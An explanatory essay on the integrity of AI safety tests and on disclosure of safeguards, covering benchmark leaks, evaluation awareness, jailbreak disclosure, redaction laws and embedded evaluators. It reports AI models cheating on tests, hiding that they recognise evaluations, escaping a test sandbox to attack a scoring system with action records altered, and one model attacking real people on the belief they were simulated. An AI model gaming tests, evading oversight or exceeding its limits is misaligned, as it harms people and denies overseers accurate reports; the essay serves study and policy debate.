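ARC Prize uses a version of this check when it verifies an outside submission. For ARC-AGI-2, the public and semi-private scores must be within 3 points of each other. This seems strict for a set of 120 puzzles, since an honest entrant could easily fail. If a system can solve half of such puzzles, chance alone will move its semi-private score by more than 3 points about half the time.

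Equal difficulty is the hardest condition to meet. ARC Prize allows a wider difference for its other versions because the public puzzles were easier than the hidden ones in ARC-AGI-1 and harder in ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reported that a program that won an earlier competition scored 39% on the public puzzles and 17% on the semi-private ones. Difficulty presumably explains some of that gap, but probably not all of it, because another approach scored 42% and 43% on the same two sets.

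Testers can avoid the problem by writing all the questions together and choosing at random which half to publish. The two halves will then differ in difficulty only by chance, which the standard error already accounts for.

Another method is to alter familiar questions slightly. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that when researchers changed the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. These drops suggest that the models had partly learned those particular tasks, though the changes may also have made some tasks harder.

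A small gap doesn't prove that a test is sound. A model that has learned the pattern behind the questions can get equally inflated scores on old and new ones. The gap also closes if the hidden questions leak, so ARC Prize treats a narrowing gap as a possible warning.

### Answers found during the test

A model that can search the web may find the answers while it is taking the test. Anthropic found this when it rechecked Claude Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. An improved detection system flagged 11 problems that the model had solved in an unintended way. When Anthropic removed the leaks and reran those problems, the model still solved eight, and its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also had 11 flagged problems, but it solved only five on the rerun, and its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

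The effect on the scores was tiny. But Anthropic's original detection system had missed these cases, so the improved one may have missed others.

A more serious case occurred in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into other companies' systems. OpenAI had relaxed the models' safety settings for the test. Angulo and colleagues report that OpenAI first said the models had obtained an answer key, but independent investigators concluded that the attack targeted the scoring system. The investigators also found that someone or something had altered the records of the models' actions, which testers normally read to check whether a model cheated.

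People who write a test therefore cannot guarantee that every later score is clean. Angulo and colleagues recommend that testers check each run and report what they find along with the score.

### When the model recognises a test

A model can recognise that it is taking a test without knowing the answers. This matters most for safety tests, which are often meant to measure how a model behaves when it believes its actions have real consequences. Even a completely new scenario may look artificial.

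The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests some AI models before their developers release them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that several properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some were weakening faster than AISI had anticipated. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, also gives this figure.

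The model considered that it might be in a test in 96% of cases, so testers cannot assume it took their scenarios to be real. It may still have dismissed the possibility in some of those cases. To judge how well the model can tell tests from ordinary work, testers would also need to know how often it has the same thought in ordinary conversations. If the rate there were 90%, the thought would be almost useless for telling the two apart, whereas a rate of 5% would mean the model was very good at recognising tests.

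Most importantly, the figure does not show that the model behaved differently. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's own report on Mythos 5.2. Anthropic examined signals inside the model during automated behavioural audits and found evidence in 43% of the transcripts that the model's awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But according to cheema, Anthropic said little about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

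Changing what the model believes gives more direct evidence. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested, and decreased when they added it. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, ran a simpler experiment, giving Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. When peralice added an opening sentence to tell the model that the task was part of a benchmark, its cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice called the work very tentative, and being told about a test is different from working it out. But a drop as large as Fable 5.2's would be enough to make a dishonest model look fairly safe.

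Testers cannot rely on a model's output to reveal whether it suspects a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the policy research group IAPS, cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified 72% of evaluations and disclosed its awareness in 11% of interactions. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within months.

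Bad behaviour in a test is informative even if the model thinks the situation is artificial. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in July 2026 in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during an AISI test. In simulated repetitions, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. A model that behaves badly whenever it believes nothing is real can do harm when that belief is wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure.

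Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in that scenario, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have recognised the scenario as a test. New secret questions would not settle this, because the model could recognise those as a test too. Testers have to make their scenarios more realistic or examine the model's internal signals. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators would need deeper access to examine those signals.

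### What outsiders cannot check

A hidden test may contain wrong answers, measure the wrong ability, or penalise good work. In the Bach task, for example, a model can write a good harmony and still fail if a check requires particular vocal ranges that the instructions do not mention. Anyone who can read the check can object to that requirement.

*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) says that keeping questions private and having a trusted third party run the test prevents leaks but makes independent verification harder. It instead proposes publishing test questions in a form that people can use for evaluation but models cannot learn from. If this worked reliably, it would remove much of the conflict between secrecy and verification, though it would not prevent a model from recognising the test.

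Developers' own tests can be even harder to check. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that outsiders cannot reproduce some of Anthropic's headline results through the public service because they depended on internal testing systems, proprietary methods or large computing budgets. According to the analysis, this is common in the industry, and Anthropic disclosed more about contamination than OpenAI or Google did.

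ARC Prize gives other reasons to trust it. It names its donors, who include AI companies, and says they get no privileged access to the hidden puzzles. Three academics review its methods, although they do not check every result. These arrangements are better than a promise alone, but an outsider still cannot inspect a hidden puzzle and argue that its answer is wrong.

Testers could disclose much more without revealing any questions. A developer, for example, could state what it had checked and admit what it did not know without making the test easier to game. Angulo and colleagues had two outside reviewers examine 41 documents about AI evaluations. None of the documents addressed all five kinds of contamination, and only 13% reported how much effort had gone into getting the best performance from the model. The reviewers often disagreed about how to classify what they read, so these results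 are approximate.

Testers can also publish old questions after replacing them. Outsiders could then check the answers and scoring, and decide whether to trust the same testers with the next set. But a developer may release a model based on the score long before anyone finds a mistake in the test. Some safety tests should probably stay secret even after they are retired, because a detailed question about making a weapon can remain dangerous for decades.

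## Who should be told how AI safeguards work?

Developers should tell the public how a safeguard works in outline, how well it did in tests and at what point they would strengthen it. They should show trained filters and unused test questions to very few people. Some details, such as an unrepaired flaw, would help both defenders and attackers, so when developers disclose them matters as much as whom they tell.

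In the table, vetted researchers are outsiders whom the developer or a third party has checked and who accept conditions such as confidentiality. The last column lists what the owner of the safeguard or test should keep secret.

| | The public | Vetted researchers | Regulators | Nobody else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | General architecture, and the attacks it does not cover | Full technical documents | Full technical documents | Nothing |
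| Test results | Scores, methods and margins of error | Raw results and transcripts | The unredacted report | Users' personal data |
| Known failures | A warning if users can protect themselves, and details after a repair or a deadline | Details while the repair is under way | Serious failures within days | Nothing |
| Thresholds | In full, before testing | In full, before testing | In full, before testing | Nothing |
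| Filter parameters | The rules on what the filter blocks | Supervised testing of the filter | Test results, and inspection on site | The trained classifier and exact monitoring instructions |
| Test questions | The method, and old questions that are safe to publish | Current questions, if they run the test | A sample, on site | All other current questions |

### Reasons for each placement

Kerckhoffs's principle implies that publishing a safeguard's general design should do little to weaken it. Anthropic's first paid testers knew the architecture of its Constitutional Classifiers and still found no universal jailbreak. Hall and colleagues say that security engineers also write down what a system does not protect against, and say they have seen less of this in AI. Such a statement would have warned companies using Stable Diffusion that its filter did not screen for violence.

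Most people will never read a technical document about a filter, but they can still benefit when specialists do. Hall and colleagues point out that people who have never studied encryption benefit from it because specialists have examined the methods their phones use. Publication also reaches specialists whom the developer would not have thought to vet, or would have preferred not to.

Somebody outside an AI company should see its raw test results, because a reader who sees only a summary has little chance of catching a mistake such as a miscounted answer. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic had issued in February, which argued that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small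 staff survey, and its summary counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but later evidence, including METR's own tests, persuaded it.

An accurate summary can also leave the wrong impression. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. Publishing the margin of error would have shown readers how close the estimate was to 2 without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

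A threshold is a level of capability or risk at which a developer has promised to do something, such as add safeguards or stop. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders can only follow a disagreement like this if they know the threshold. Publishing it in advance also makes it harder for the developer to move it after seeing the results. Keeping it secret from outsiders would not stop a developer from adjusting its tests to stay just under the limit, as Goodhart's law predicts, because the developer usually sets the limit itself.

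For known failures, the main question is when to disclose them. The gap in Anthropic's biological weapons filters for contractors lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, and the company disclosed it on 14 August, when an attacker could do little with the information. Constantin noticed that most news coverage led with another part of the same document, so publication does not guarantee attention. A regulator should have heard long before August, in case it wanted to check whether anyone had used the gap.

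The trained classifier should stay with the developer, because every extra copy could leak. Regulators can judge a filter from test results and inspections. Current test questions should go to the people who run the test and be kept from those who train the model.

### Reporting a flaw

Security researchers distinguish two ways of publishing a flaw. Under full disclosure, the finder immediately publishes all the details. This puts pressure on the owner to fix the flaw, but attackers may use it before a fix exists. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the owner first and the public later, after allowing time for a fix. Hall and colleagues report that the security community broadly accepts coordinated disclosure, including eventual publication, but still argues about how long to wait.

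A short delay in disclosing a flaw is easier to justify than permanent secrecy, because attackers have less time to find the flaw independently. Suppose the chance that one does so is 20% each year. Over a six-week delay, the chance is about 2.5%. Over ten years, it is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. The 20% is only an illustration, and AI agents that search for flaws would probably raise the real figure.

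Coordinated disclosure is more complicated in AI because it is not always clear whom to tell. Hall and colleagues give the example of a model that can be made to reproduce its training data. Someone who finds this flaw could tell the developer, the owner of the data or the people the data describe, and their interests may conflict. A jailbreak that works on several companies' models also complicates disclosure, because the first company to publish a fix may reveal the flaw to attackers before the others have their own fixes ready.

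Many companies now pay bug bounties to people who report security flaws. A forerunner was a 1991 challenge in which the cryptography company RSA offered prizes for finding weaknesses in its system. Bounties matter because criminals also pay for information about flaws. Park and Park quote an anonymous hacker who reports flaws today but would have taken "every dollar I could get" 10 or 15 years earlier, when money was short.

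Their model gives a rough idea of how large a bounty has to be. If reporting a flaw earns 1.5, and choosing a closed system raises a good examiner's chance of being first by 30 percentage points, the extra chance is worth 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45, less than the cost of 1. A bounty that raised the reward for reporting above 3.33 would make the closed system worth a good examiner's time, even if criminals still paid more.

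A developer could get the same result by cutting the good examiner's cost below 0.45. Legal protection is one of the cheapest ways to do this, because a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith costs a developer almost nothing. It also doesn't help criminals, who ignore the terms of service anyway. Hall and colleagues found that the terms of many prominent AI tools prohibit or discourage the work needed to find flaws, and that developers have told some researchers to redact parts of their findings. In computer security, some bounty programmes have terms that forbid the testing they are supposed to reward.

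### Flaws that are hard to fix

The main objection to this approach is that it assumes somebody can repair the flaw. A programmer can often correct a software bug by changing a few lines of code, but a jailbreak exploits what a model learned in training, and a developer who trains the model to resist one example may leave it open to similar ones. If the model's weights are public, nobody can recall the copies, so publishing the flaw may help attackers for years.

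Flaws can also carry over from one model to another. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues developed attacks on small open models that also worked on commercial ones, including ChatGPT and Bard. They told the companies before publishing so the companies could block the specific examples, but the researchers thought it was unclear how to fix the underlying weakness.

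Some people therefore think that AI has more in common with biosecurity than with computer security. Hall and colleagues discuss this suggestion by the AI researcher Sam Marks, who drew on Jeff Kaufman's account of how norms differ between the two fields. A software company can release a fix overnight, but a vaccine takes months at best, so people who work on dangerous viruses have good reason to be more careful about what they publish. Hall and colleagues note that treating AI like biosecurity would make it more of a government responsibility than it is now.

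They answer the general argument for secrecy by saying that a flaw is dangerous whether or not anyone has described it. Somebody else can find a hidden flaw, and other designers may repeat the mistake in the meantime. They also describe a case in which publication helped even though a repair was impossible. Companies and public bodies used to release "anonymised" data, such as people's film-viewing histories, because they believed nobody could tell whose it was. Researchers showed that they could identify some of the people. The data could not be taken back, but organisations became much more reluctant to release more of it.

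Publication helped there because data owners could act on the warning. The same test, whether the people warned can act, works for AI. A hospital that learns a model's filter is unreliable can restrict what it uses the model for without seeing a working attack. Someone who finds a weakness can therefore announce early that it exists and which products have it, but withhold the method. If the method would help somebody build a biological weapon, there may never be a good time to publish it, and the finder should share it only with people who can work on a defence.

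The biosecurity comparison is more convincing for safeguards on downloadable models than for a filter on a developer's server. Anthropic restored Fable 5 with a new classifier in 19 days, so a deadline of a few weeks or months is reasonable for such a filter.

### What the law lets developers withhold

The European Union, California and New York have written rules that require developers of the most capable models to disclose some of this information. All three let developers withhold details from the public, but they differ in what officials receive.

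The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but a company can use it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter give the European AI Office their safety framework and a report on each of their riskier models. They may redact the model report only where national security law requires it. Companies publish summaries where people need them to assess or reduce serious risks, but can leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

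Under the code, signatories must also give independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, and may not retaliate against them for testing in good faith or publishing what they find. Evaluators have to follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can normally delay publication by no more than 30 working days. The delay can be longer in exceptional cases, for example if publication would materially increase the risk.

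California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a report when they release a new model. They may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must say what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the original for five years. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The public cannot obtain these reports under the state's public records law.

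New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version required developers to publish their safety protocols but let them make redactions to protect public safety, trade secrets, privacy and legally confidential information. The attorney general and the state's homeland security division could see the protocols with only the redactions that federal law required. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing amendments with the legislature. The amendments modelled much of the act on California's law but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, which is shorter than California's.

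Officials learn the most under the European code, because they receive the model reports almost in full without having to ask. California does more for the public, because readers can at least see what kind of information is missing. Both allow redactions for commercial reasons as well as for safety, and readers may not be able to tell how much each reason contributed.

### Evaluators inside the companies

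Developers have also begun to let outside evaluators work on their premises. Evaluators used to test mainly the finished model, shortly before its release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that evaluators need to work inside the company because some of the worst risks arise earlier, while the developer is using the model internally, and many depend on the company's own procedures.

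Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given a team from METR "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*). It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

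OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. The detailed terms vary. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months at the company, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under Apollo's conditions, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say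 so.

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has a shorter, unpaid pilot of six weeks. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on requests for more access, though Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models that worry Apollo most. The complete findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company, but not to anyone outside the company.

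In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access". Critics told NPR that the programme fell well short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

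### Comparison with television's confidential licences

These agreements somewhat resemble ETSI's confidential licences for the Common Scrambling Algorithm. A licensee who noticed that many broadcasters' keys were too short could not have cited the specification to warn the public. Licensees also wanted to sell receivers and had no particular reason to look for flaws.

Evaluators are there to find problems, and they can publish their conclusions. In May 2026, for example, METR wrote that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. METR can also tell readers how much a redaction matters. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), it judged that disclosing the five redactions it examined would add little to public understanding. No one bound by ETSI's terms could have given the public a similar assessment.

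The protection was weaker in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Other experts, who might interpret that material differently, cannot see it.

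Independent publication thus avoids part of the weakness in television's licensing, because the public learns that a problem exists and whether a company has removed something important. But outsiders still cannot repeat the analysis to check it, as Simpson and colleagues did when they found an error in earlier work on the leaked cipher. If METR has misinterpreted the redacted evidence, only METR and Anthropic could notice.

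Companies could reduce this problem without publishing everything. They could show the same evidence to a second evaluator, chosen by someone outside the company, and ask for a separate conclusion. They could also set a date for lifting commercial redactions, since details of how a company trained its models in 2026 will probably be worth much less to competitors in 2029. A redaction that hides a working attack may need to last longer.

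Lawmakers could be another check. The British Parliament's business and science committee asked Anthropic for METR's full text. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused on 4 December 2026 because the material was commercially sensitive, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, asked the same day for a confidential copy by 11 December. His committee does not build AI models, so the stated reason for the redactions applies to it only if it might leak the redacted material. Anthropic could keep the only copy and let the members read it under supervision.
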